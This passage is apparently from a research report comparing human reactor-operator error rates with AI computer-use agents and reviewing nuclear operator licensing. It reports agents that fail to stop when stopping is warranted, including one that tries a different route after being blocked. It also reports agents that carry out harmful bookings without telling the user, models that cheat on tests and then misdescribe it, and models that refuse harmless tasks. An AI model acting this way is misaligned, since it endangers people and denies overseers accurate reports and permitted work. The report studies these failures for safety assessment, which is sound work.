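Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. For eight pairs of actions, they calculated how often students who failed the first action also failed the second. The rates ranged from 20% to 100%. They conclude that no single level of dependence fits all pairs. That is probably right, but each pair had only 12 to 16 trials. Only one or two students per pair failed both actions, and the 100% rate for one pair comes from a single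 student.

The estimates may also be too high. Yang and Park assumed that a student's independent error probability was 0.001, the SPAR-H value for an action, although students failed the first action of these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials. If the true probability for the second action were 10%, the lowest estimated weight would fall from 20% to 11%. Weaker students also fail more often at both actions, which looks like dependence in the data. The same student performed both actions in each pair, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about one person checking another.

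In a preliminary result, the estimated weight was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different areas of the interface. This hints that a check made on a separate display might catch more errors, but the idea needs a proper test with two people.

IDHEAS, the NRC's newer model, drops the five levels. Instead, an analyst considers how a first failure changes the situation for later actions, including whether the actions involve the same system, people, location or procedure, and whether they come close together in time. This should produce better-reasoned estimates, but it doesn't make up for missing data.

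### What simulators have measured

Researchers can calculate error rates from simulator studies because they know how many chances operators had to make each error, which accident reports don't show. But good operators make few errors, so measuring these rates takes many hours of their time, which is expensive.

The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility deals with the second problem by training university students to play reactor operators in a simplified control room. A researcher acts as the senior operator so every session follows the same course. Hughes and colleagues compared three tasks (checking a value, detecting a change and carrying out an instruction) on desktop and touchscreen displays. Detection was the hardest task and created the highest workload in every session. The NRC later ran a follow-up with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator.

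That result fits the work of a long, quiet shift, when operators watch for something that hardly ever happens. But it doesn't give an error probability for professionals. The facility's experiments focused on workload, and workload and performance didn't always change together. Students also lack the knowledge to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, so the experiments didn't include that part of the job.

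Yang and Park drew on a data collection with the same trade-off, in which 36 students and 36 professionals used two simplified simulators. They had to use the students' results because the professionals rarely made errors.

Their data are also a small sample of errors on soft controls. Soft controls add ways to go wrong that physical switches lack, such as acting on the wrong screen or believing a controller is in manual when it is in automatic. Yang and Park chose actions that had gone wrong at least once or that could cause the whole scenario to fail, so the students' failure rates of 6% to 33% shouldn't be read as a general rate for soft controls.

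Records from professional training are more realistic. The NRC's SACADA database records how crews perform against a list of expected responses. In one scenario Chang describes, one of 14 crews failed to notice that a cooling-water pump had stopped, even though there were no distracting alarms and nothing else made the pump's alarm hard to see. The trainers attributed the miss to poor practices and a lack of a questioning attitude. No procedure step had told the crews to look, and Chang reports that most missed signals in the database were ones crews had to notice without a prompt.

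One failure in 14 is 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 34%. A sample this small can reveal a serious weakness but can't confirm an error rate such as 0.004 (0.4%). At that rate, 14 crews would make, on average, one error in about 18 repetitions of the whole exercise.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collects similar data from full-scope simulators through HuREX, recording both errors and opportunities for error. Pooling such collections would help, but Chang reports that early comparisons found differences between simulator data and other sources, such as maintenance records, that are too large to ignore. The causes are still unclear. Until someone explains them, it seems unwise to apply an error probability from one kind of work to another.

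#### Predictions against crews

In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts used different human reliability analysis (HRA) methods to predict how 14 licensed crews would handle simulated accidents at the Halden research simulator in Norway. Assessors then compared the predictions with what the crews did.

In one accident scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator and crews had to isolate the damaged generator within a set time. One of the 14 crews missed the time limit when the usual signs were present, and seven missed it when a second fault hid some of those signs. The crews were the same and the task was much the same, so the difference came mainly from the information they had.

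A later step closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve kept leaking after the crews had told it to close. For seven crews the indicator wrongly showed the valve as closed, and none of them shut the backup valve within five minutes. The other seven saw that it was still open, and all of them shut the backup valve in time. Missing a five-minute target is far less serious than a core meltdown, and the crews might well have found the leak later. Still, almost 30 years after the accident, one misleading light made a large difference to how trained crews responded.

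The analysts' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. Chang says IDHEAS was meant to reduce this variation between analysts and methods, among other problems. The methods were more useful for identifying which actions would be difficult than for estimating exactly how difficult they would be.

### The usual credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries rarely analyse each operator action in this much detail. They commonly use layer of protection analysis, which gives each safeguard a rounded probability of failing when needed. The usual figure for an operator's response to an alarm is 0.1. If a tank would otherwise overflow once a year, a good alarm and a trained operator reduce that to about once in ten years.

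This is 25 times the 0.004 in the SPAR-H example, partly because it is deliberately cautious but mostly because it covers much more. The sensor and alarm must work, and the operator must notice the alarm, understand it, choose the right response and complete it in time.

The credit applies only if the alarm is clear, the response is written down and practised, and there is enough time to complete it. The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem, so one that relies on the failed sensor gets no credit. A failure probability of 0.1 seems too optimistic for an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven.

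### Uncertainty and recovery

These methods are less precise than a single error probability suggests. THERP gives a range for most of its values. In the final handbook, the 0.003 probability of selecting a wrong control has a range of about 0.001 to 0.009. SPAR-H's standard treatment produces a far wider range, with a 90% range of roughly 0.00002 to 0.015 for an average of 0.004. Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA are asked to test how sensitive their result is to their assumptions, but Chang acknowledges that the method doesn't yet include guidance for putting a range on that result.

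Operators and their colleagues correct many errors before they do any harm, so an error probability can refer either to all errors or only to uncorrected ones. If operators make an error in 0.4% of opportunities and catch half of these in time, the probability of an uncorrected error is 0.2%. There is no general recovery rate, because recovery depends on whether operators can see the error clearly and have time to fix it.

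IDHEAS accounts for much of error recovery indirectly, by raising the error probability when nobody checks the work. Analysts can't always tell whether that probability already includes a later chance to recover, so they could count it twice. When a tank is filling slowly, for instance, rising readings and a second alarm give the operator several more chances to notice a valve left open, while a loss of feedwater gives fewer chances to catch an error.

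### Simulated operators

Because data on human operators are scarce, some researchers have started to simulate the operators. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had language models play three-person crews in the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents. They gave each model a role with a rank and typical behaviour under stress, and the crew members talked to each other while the program fed them events from the accident's historical timeline. A report program then extracted measures such as how long the crew took to correct its diagnosis.

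The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes on average, compared with 138 in reality. The simulation's design makes this match less impressive. It covers only about 150 minutes, and a hidden moderator corrects any agent that recovers in a historically implausible way. A crew that noticed the open valve after 20 minutes would have been steered back towards failure. The models' training data may also have included accounts of both accidents. Even with this help, the simulations passed only 43.5% of the checks for historical plausibility for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl.

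A simulation like this might help researchers think of ways a junior operator's doubts go unheard, which they could then test with real crews. But its output isn't human data, so they can't use it to estimate an operator's error probability. Using it as the human baseline for an AI agent would mean comparing one model with another.

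## How do agents' errors differ from operators' errors?

Nobody yet knows whether agents or operators would make fewer errors in a control room, because nobody seems to have published a study that gives both the same test. But they do seem to make different kinds of errors. Agents often carry on after seeing a reason to stop, and they correct themselves less than people do. Operators get tired and miss rare signals. Copies of one agent can also make the same mistake at every plant that uses them, which could matter more than a modest difference in average error rates.

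### Why the published numbers don't compare

An obvious way to compare a benchmark score with a human error probability is to convert it into a failure rate per step. If an agent completes a share S of its tasks and each task takes n steps, the rate is

q = 1 − S^(1/n)

The table applies this to the original OSWorld, using the score Wang and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 5, and to three runs from *OSWorld 2.0*.

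| Test | Success | Steps per task | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | about 30 | 0.006 |
| OSWorld, student testers | 72.4% | about 30 (assumed) | 0.011 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8, several actions per turn | 20.6% | 482 | 0.003 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8, one action per turn | 18.5% | 191 | 0.009 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7, one action per turn | 13.9% | 318 | 0.006 |

Two comparisons between the agent's error rates and human ones mean little. The figures, taken literally, show that the agent makes about half as many errors per step as the students, and the lowest rate, 0.003, equals THERP's value for an operator selecting the wrong control.

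The value of q depends on what counts as a step. Opus 4.8 completed nearly the same share of workflows with and without batching, yet its rate per action is almost three times as high without batching. Counting turns instead of actions raises the batched rate from 0.003 to 0.015. The students' rate is even less certain, because it assumes 30 steps per task, a count taken from an agent. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, wrote out a human path for each of the 369 tasks and found that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. If the students needed only 15 steps per task, their rate would be 0.021.

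The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. An agent that misunderstands one task in six but otherwise makes no errors would score 83% on OSWorld. The formula would give it an error rate of 0.006 per step, but that rate would not measure how accurately it clicks.

Finally, the formula assumes that one failed step ruins the task. Opus 4.8 averaged 67 steps per task on OSWorld-Pro, and about one in ten made no progress towards the current subgoal. If every such step ruined the task, it would have finished fewer than one task in 1,000, but it finished 77.7%. Some of those steps were probably harmless looking around, and the AI judge was much less reliable on progress than on completion. Still, most unproductive steps clearly don't ruin the task, so q is a poor measure of how often agents go wrong.

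Even a sound q would combine every cause of failure, whereas a human error probability covers one named error, usually by trained staff rather than students. For now, comparing the kinds of error is more informative than comparing q with human error probabilities.

### Wrong targets, skipped steps and missing checks

Both people and agents select the wrong control. Shen and colleagues report that agents working from screenshots pick a neighbouring button, the wrong cell or an outdated menu item, especially on dense screens. Plant displays are often very dense. People cope better than agents with small changes in layout and unexpected dialog boxes, but can be slower at repetitive data entry.

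When people know what they are trying to do at a computer, their errors are mostly slips. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined a sample from 22,600 recorded human demonstrations and found mostly mis-clicks, typos and wrong menus. In the paper's test set for agents, errors had a median horizon of 17 steps, which is roughly how far the trouble reached through the run. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human recordings averaged only 19 steps and the agent test set deliberately uses long workflows. The difference still matters in a plant, because a wrong assumption at step 3 can make every later step look correct.

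Agents also pursue fewer additional goals than people, though they usually reach the same main goal, according to *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026). An agent using a screen reader averaged 1.17 goals per task, compared with about 1.5 for people. Some of those extra goals may have been unnecessary, but control room operators sometimes find faults by pursuing one, such as glancing at a neighbouring trend on the way to a valve.

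When agents fail to verify their work, the reason often differs from an operator's. The seven Halden crews that left a leaking valve uncorrected had an indicator that wrongly showed it as closed. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents often submitted work without checking it, although an accurate record was available. Sometimes they noticed a problem but didn't change their plan. Over hundreds of steps, they also lost early information that they had stored only in their own running text. Operators have lapses too, but they can mark their place in a procedure, and a colleague may remember what they've forgotten.

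A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for agents. Of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. These shares are rough, because fewer than a third of the 108 workflows are that short. Agents struggled with things people barely notice doing, such as catching a moving pop-up or checking whether an edited video came out right. A plant that first gave an agent the jobs people find easy could therefore be giving it jobs that are hard for agents.

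### Carrying on when something says stop

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) defines "blind goal-directedness" as an agent's tendency to pursue a goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks in three equal groups. In the first, a harmless request becomes harmful in context, such as posting a file that turns out to contain a threat. In the second, the request is ambiguous and the agent has to guess or ask. In the third, the task is contradictory or impossible.

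Across nine models, agents showed this behaviour on 80.8% of tasks on average and fully carried out the unwanted action on 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 showed the behaviour least often, on 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, on 95.5%. Small models completed fewer of the unwanted actions, mainly because they were less capable. Telling the agents to consider safety and context cut the average rate of the behaviour to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before acting cut it to 61.4%.

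Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the 80.8% figure doesn't show how often it happens in everyday work. The examples are still worrying. When asked to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, which the disk couldn't hold, some agents failed in the graphical interface and then tried powerful disk commands, after which the virtual machine sometimes wouldn't start. In a plant, an agent whose command is blocked should find out why, because trying another route to the same action could defeat the interlock that blocked it.

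Those models are from 2025 or earlier. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a related problem, in which no single screen shows the danger. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to one page, the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. According to another, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A harmless version of the task, identical except that the tub is at 32 °C, reveals whether an agent stays safe simply by refusing everything. The server logs what the agent booked, so the main results need no AI judge.

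The table shows some of the 17 configurations. "Reasoning" here means that the model writes out its thinking before it acts.

| Model | Carried out the harm | Completed the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high reasoning | 47.3% | 95.3% |
| Kimi-K3, maximum reasoning | 37.8% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high reasoning | 17.5% | 93.0% |
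| GPT-6.1-sol, low reasoning | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high reasoning | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The best proprietary models have nearly eliminated the harm, but they left a lot of harmless work undone. Opus 5.5 stopped on about a fifth of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol's 0.2% is mostly an artefact, because at high reasoning it usually ran out of steps before booking anything. An agent that calls a person unnecessarily one time in five might be acceptable on an inspection round, but during a loss of feedwater those calls would take time that the crew may not have.

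The models that did harm had usually seen the evidence. General-purpose open-weight and flagship models opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs. When Zhou and colleagues showed some of these models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models with reasoning said to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. Yet those models still did 18% to 51% of the harms. In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway. Questioning such an agent about a scenario would therefore be a poor way to predict how it would act in that scenario.

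Where a warning appeared also mattered. When the user's instruction included one sentence about the hazard, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning caused the harm in 7.6% of runs. When the same sentence was in an email on the screen instead, the model caused the harm in 58.3%. Reasoning cut these figures to 2.2% and 16.4%. The same model also almost always ignored a spending limit that it had seen only on screen, so the problem is not limited to safety. Most warnings in a control room appear on the screen, such as a maintenance tag on a pump symbol.

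SEAM does not measure how often people would make these harmful bookings during a working day. Two human annotators, asked about a sample of the tasks, never chose to go ahead with one, but they were judging the tasks rather than doing them, and the agents were good at judging too. Busy people also continue with a plan after the situation has changed, a well-known problem in aviation.

### Reporting success that didn't happen

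If an agent makes an error and reports it, the crew has a chance to fix it. In SEAM, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning made the harmful booking without telling the user about the problem in 50.3% of runs, and made the booking but mentioned the problem in only 1.6%.

Sometimes an agent gets a good score by exploiting a loophole without doing the task. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures this kind of cheating across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The scenarios aren't control-room tasks, so these rates won't carry over directly. But the nearly eightyfold spread suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that a single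 error rate for agents in general would mean little.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five leading models for cheating in cybersecurity tests and found it in all five, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify. For example, "flow restored" is easy to check against a meter, but "all 29 readings taken" is much harder to check without repeating the round.

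Operators also falsify records. Inspectors have caught nuclear plant staff signing for rounds they never walked, sometimes by comparing the logs with door records. An agent's clicks and screenshots give a more complete record, so a plant could check every round automatically, as long as the agent can't edit that record.

### Speed and attention

Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, running on GPT-4.1, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Double-spacing two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 seconds or less for a typical user. Agent S2 spent 75% to 94% of its time planning and reviewing its own actions. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each request to the model included the history of the task so far.

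More recent agents take fewer steps but are still slow. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests short tasks on individual interface components, agents that worked from an element list or labelled marks typically needed no more steps than a person. The fastest configuration, GPT-5.4 mini with labelled marks, took 3.7 times as long as the human reference. The slowest, GPT-5 mini working from pixels, took 21.5 times as long, or about 72 seconds per successful task, which implies that people needed only three or four seconds.

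These are small models on tiny tasks, so the ratios may not hold for a stronger agent on a real procedure, but they do show how little time an agent might have to spare. If a median crew restores feedwater in five minutes, an agent that takes 3.7 times as long would need 18.5 minutes, just inside the 20-minute limit assumed in the earlier example. That estimate scales all five minutes, but crews spend part of that time waiting for valves and pumps, which take equally long whoever operates them. An agent would also save the time crews spend talking.

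Agents have an advantage over operators when nothing happens for hours. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Control-room operators also work nights, when they are more likely to be sleepy. An agent doesn't get bored or sleepy, so it can check a reading at 4 a.m. exactly as it did at noon.

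This advantage is limited because an agent sees only the screenshots it takes, and each one costs money. Opus 4.8 cost about 70 cents per turn on *OSWorld 2.0*. At that price, checking the screen every five seconds would cost about $6,000 over a 12-hour shift, though a cheaper model with a shorter history would cost much less. Ordinary alarm software already monitors most values continuously for almost nothing, so an agent would help mainly with problems that have no alarm, such as a slow drift across several readings. None of the benchmarks above has an agent watch a quiet screen for a whole shift, so it is also an assumption that an agent would stay attentive for that long.

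### Recovery from error

People correct themselves more than agents do. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared keystrokes in text-based programs and found that deletions made up 8.2% of people's input but 0.9% of the agent's. The agent may simply have made fewer typos and had less to delete. But agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often fail and still spend only a small share of their activity on recovery and repair, which makes the low deletion rate look more like a weakness.

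Asking an agent to reconsider an action helps only modestly. Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the last page before a booking and asked whether to carry out the action. This reduced harmful bookings by 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. The question worked much better when the relevant fact about the person was on the current page. When the agent had read the fact earlier, in an email, it said to stop on only 2% to 14% of the harmful tasks. A confirmation box on a plant display might therefore work better if it repeated the relevant readings than if it asked "Are you sure?"

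*Lost in Recovery* (2026) measures how well agents recover from errors separately from how often they make them. The method first replays successful runs to confirm that the same actions give the same result. It then puts the agent into a wrong state, lets it try to recover, and replays the rest of the original actions to check whether the task still succeeds. A training simulator could test crews and agents in much the same way by starting them with one valve in the wrong position. This would also show how well an agent takes over from a person who has made a mistake.

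### Copies that fail together

Suppose 100 power plants run the same agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of mishandling a grid disturbance that reaches all the plants. If the copies fail independently, the chance that ten or more plants fail together is less than one in 10 million. If the copies all behave identically, there is a 1% chance that all 100 plants fail at once. An average of one plant fails in both cases, but a grid that can usually withstand losing one plant can't withstand losing 100.

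*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model for cases between these extremes. With probability ρ, the copies all get the same result, and otherwise they succeed or fail independently. If each fails with probability p, then

chance that all k copies fail = ρp + (1 − ρ)p^k

With p at 1% and three copies, the chance that all three err is one in a million when ρ is 0, about one in 2,000 when ρ is 0.05, and about one in 200 when ρ is 0.5. At the two higher values, adding more copies barely helps, because the first term doesn't depend on k. For two copies, the formula is the same one THERP uses for one operator checking another, with ρ as the weight. Low dependence in THERP corresponds to ρ = 0.05 and high dependence to ρ = 0.5. A copy of an agent that checks another copy's work is like a colleague with exactly the same training, so ρ could well be above 0.5.

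No one has measured how often copies of an agent make the same error on control screens, but other tasks give some idea. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model each judge the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. All three were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Adjusting for the fact that some cases are hard for everyone removed the excess for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, but copies of the more accurate Claude Opus 5.5 were still all wrong together 1.66 times as often as expected. The errors of better models, though fewer, may be more alike.

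Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agreed more when the models were accurate, or came from the same developer or base architecture. A plant would presumably want two accurate models, whose errors are more likely to agree. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). That was about twice what a statistical model based on pairs of models predicted, so testing models two at a time can miss failures common to all of them. However, 17 problems is a small number, and a few may be faulty.

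In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the versions failed on the same cases much more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with AI-written programs. Of the 146 pairs in different programming languages whose failures could be compared, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Different agents also produced many matching failures, though plenty of pairs differed.

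The NRT-Bench results are more hopeful because no recorded attack defeated all four models. Whether models fail together may depend on the cause. A persuasive message exploits one model's habits, while a confusing screen or an ambiguous procedure can mislead all of them. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) adds that agents with nothing else in common still fail together if they all read the same faulty data. Using different models would therefore not protect a plant whose agents all rely on one broken flow meter.

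A plant would need repeated runs to measure how often two agents make the same error, since a single run can miss an occasional error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model five times on every question and compares all 25 pairings of two models' runs. It divides the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose agent A opens the wrong valve in two of five runs and agent B opens the same valve in three of five. Both are wrong in 6 pairings and at least one is wrong in 19, so the result is 32%. If B had opened a different wrong valve, the result would be zero, and comparing the two agents' choices would have exposed every error.

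Operators' errors aren't independent either. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor. Operators at both plants had learned the same rule about the pressuriser level, and both crews cut back the emergency cooling because that level was rising. The Davis-Besse crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes, compared with more than two hours at Three Mile Island, and their reactor was running at low power, so the core wasn't damaged. Shared training led to the same mistake at both plants, but differences between the crews and conditions limited the harm at Davis-Besse. Identical agents would vary less than crews do. In *Beyond Task Completion*, the agent's repeated runs were more regular than different people's attempts at the same task.

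An agent that always fails on a particular screen is easier to catch in testing than one that fails there occasionally, and one correction can then reach every plant that uses the agent. Warnings don't always reach human operators at other plants. Those at Three Mile Island never received the warning from the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. However, a faulty update to an agent would spread just as fast as a correction, so plants would be wise to install updates on different days.

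### The study that would settle the comparison

A fair study would put licensed crews and agents through the same scenarios on the same full-scope simulator, with the same displays and procedures. Shen and colleagues recommend that researchers start human and agent runs from the same state, score the end states the same way, and exclude runs spoiled by a test-system crash. A control-room study would also have to score the steps taken as well as the end state, and keep the simulated plant running while the agent computes its next action.

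The action log that Park and colleagues designed for their feedwater prototype would suit a comparison of agents and crews. It records each proposed action with the procedure step and the state of the simulator before and after. If both groups' actions were logged this way, researchers could calculate how often each kind of error occurred per opportunity to make it. Experienced trainers could then score the logs without knowing which came from a crew. They should give credit for justified calls for help and record corrected errors separately from uncorrected ones.

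Repetition is a harder problem, because an agent can attempt one scenario 500 times but a crew remembers it after the first. Those 500 runs would also provide evidence about only one agent, as 500 shifts by the same person would about only one operator. The study would therefore need many crews with a few scenarios each, and many runs of each of several agents. It should also include crews working with an agent, since a plant would probably start by using agents alongside crews, and even a good agent could make its supervisors less attentive.

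As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study comparing agents' errors with operators' errors. Park and colleagues state that their work doesn't make this comparison and suggest it as future research. An easier first step would be to rebuild the Halden scenario with the ruptured tube and the leaking relief valve, and give it to several agents. Results already exist for 14 licensed crews, including seven that saw a false "closed" light. The comparison would be rough because the displays would differ from those at Halden, but it would show whether the same false light misleads agents.

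## How are human operators and control equipment approved?

Regulators approve operators by examining each person, and they approve safety equipment by analysing how it could fail. An agent could take most of an operator's examination, but a pass would prove less about an agent than about a person. The equipment rules suit an agent because it is software, but they depend on a specification detailed enough to check the software against, and nobody can write one for a large neural network.

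### Licensing a reactor operator

The NRC licenses reactor operators individually under Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). An operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), the text of Part 55 in the government's online edition (the eCFR), requires an applicant to complete the plant's training programme and pass a medical examination before getting a licence. The applicant must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces it.

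The written examination samples 14 topics, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, plus seven more for senior operators. Under NUREG-1021, the NRC's examination standard, operators answer 75 multiple-choice questions and senior operators answer 100. The pass mark is 80%, so an operator can get 15 questions wrong and still pass.

The operating test has two parts. In the walkthrough, the applicant performs or talks through separate jobs, such as starting a backup pump. In the simulator part, a small crew handles a series of faults while examiners watch. The examiners grade each applicant on competencies such as diagnosing events, using procedures, operating the controls and communicating. Good communication can't make up for poor diagnosis. Errors count most against an applicant on critical tasks, which are actions that would have serious consequences for the plant if done wrong. NRC's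 *NUREG-1021 Revision 12* (2021), a set of training slides for the latest revision, lists critical tasks and the grading of errors among the agency's changes.

The NRC also checks the test itself. A plant may draft its own examination, and examiners then mark each item as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) works through a draft in which four of 15 walkthrough jobs and three of 33 simulator events were unsatisfactory, or 14.6% of all the items. This check happens before anyone takes the test, whereas OSWorld's developers had to fix hundreds of problems after researchers had been using it for a year.

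A licence covers only the controls it names at one plant, and the holder can't transfer it. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the company. To keep it active, an operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who works fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job.

Licensed operators requalify continually, with an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. The standard programme in Part 55 includes practising a loss of both normal and emergency feedwater every year, so operators regularly rehearse the second example task in this report.

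These requirements were in force in mid-July 2026, but they may change. A 2025 executive order requires the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by late November 2026. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a planned rule on reactor licensing and oversight that would amend Part 55 and seven other parts.

### Who may work the controls

Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(i), forbids a plant from letting anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator work the controls. The main exception is for trainees, who may work them under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator.

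Part 55 defines "controls" narrowly, as mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's reactivity or power level. Reading 29 values on an inspection round doesn't involve the controls, so this rule wouldn't stop an agent from doing it. For equipment that may affect reactivity or power less directly, 50.54(j) requires only that a licensed operator at the controls knows about and consents to its operation.

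The feedwater valve is harder to classify. It acts on the steam generator, which affects the reactor only through the temperature of the returning water, so it could fall in the less strict category. But Part 55 lets a trainee count manual feedwater control towards the five required changes in power or reactivity. A plant that wanted an agent to move this valve would need the NRC's view first.

It is also unclear whether software counts as "anyone", and the NRC doesn't appear to have ruled on the question. Reactors have long had automatic systems that move control rods or adjust feedwater, and nobody licenses those systems as operators. An agent could be treated as another automatic system, although it would use the operator's own screens and choose what to do next, while existing systems follow fixed control laws that engineers have analysed.

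### Reactors that need little from their operators

Part 53 is a new, optional set of rules for advanced reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The rules divide plants into two classes by whether safety in an accident depends on operators taking action.

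The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria a plant must meet to qualify for the class that doesn't depend on human operators. The first three require the plant to meet its safety limits without counting on human action, and to show this in both its risk assessment and its division of work between people and machines. Under the fourth, credible human errors must not disable the safety features, and equipment failures must not require manual action. Under the fifth, human action must not be important as a backup either.

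At such a plant, the rule itself licenses anyone who is employed as an operator and complies with its restrictions, so operators don't apply to the NRC individually. The company trains and examines them under a programme the NRC has approved and reports their names once a year. The NRC can suspend any of them. In the other class, operators still need individual licences, but according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), a plant can use analysis to set its staffing. Under the older rules, this would have required an exemption.

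The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allow only licensed people to work the reactor controls, even at plants that don't depend on operators for safety. Those people must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are.

Part 53 gives automation a larger role in one case. A plant may change its output automatically in response to signals from the grid if an unsafe request can be refused immediately, and an automated control system may do the refusing without a person involved. The rules define automation as a device or system that partly or fully accomplishes a function or task. An agent would fit this definition, though the NRC was almost certainly thinking of conventional control systems.

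The eCFR text also requires each applicant to describe the roles of people and automation, and a plant could use that description to declare what an agent would do. Another provision requires a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, which would help an agent as much as a person. The light at Three Mile Island didn't give that indication.

A plant of the self-reliant class looks like the safest place to try an agent, because a wrong action should do little harm, but analysts might have to repeat their analysis for the agent. The fourth criterion covers *credible human errors*, so they would have to add any errors the agent can make that they would never expect of a person, such as entering a hundred commands in a minute.

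In May 2026, the NRC proposed a rule for very small reactors. The agency's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, says the rule includes remote and autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that under the rule, a single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

### Grid operators, and a system without state licences

Requirements for electricity grid operators in the United States and much of Canada are lighter. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) certifies the operators who balance supply and demand and direct the transmission network. Its standard PER-003 requires grid control centres to staff their real-time positions with certified people. The certification exam is multiple choice and has no simulator component. A certificate lasts three years, and operators renew it through continuing education that includes simulation exercises. PER-005 requires each organisation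 to train its operators for the specific tasks they perform there and verify that they can do them.

PER-003 allows uncertified staff to do the work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. This resembles how a control centre might first use an agent, although the provision was meant for trainees. Grid control centres already run automatic generation control, software that adjusts power stations every few seconds and doesn't need a certificate.

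Britain doesn't license individual reactor operators. The company that holds the nuclear site licence decides who is competent, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation inspects its arrangements and can intervene. Condition 12 of the licence requires the company to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" do work that may affect safety. The company appoints "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise the most important operations. It also has to maintain a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough.

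The British approach would be easier to adapt to an agent, because a company could make its argument without waiting for a new kind of licence. But the company would have to judge a technology that it probably understands less well than it understands its own staff. The condition also refers to persons, so a human would have to remain in control of the operation.

### Would an examination work for an agent?

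An examination tests only a small sample of an operator's work. It works for people because their abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can explain why the pressuriser level rises while the reactor is losing water, and then deals with one leak on the simulator, can probably deal with a slightly different leak. Examiners also assume many abilities they never test, such as noticing when every value on a screen has stopped changing.

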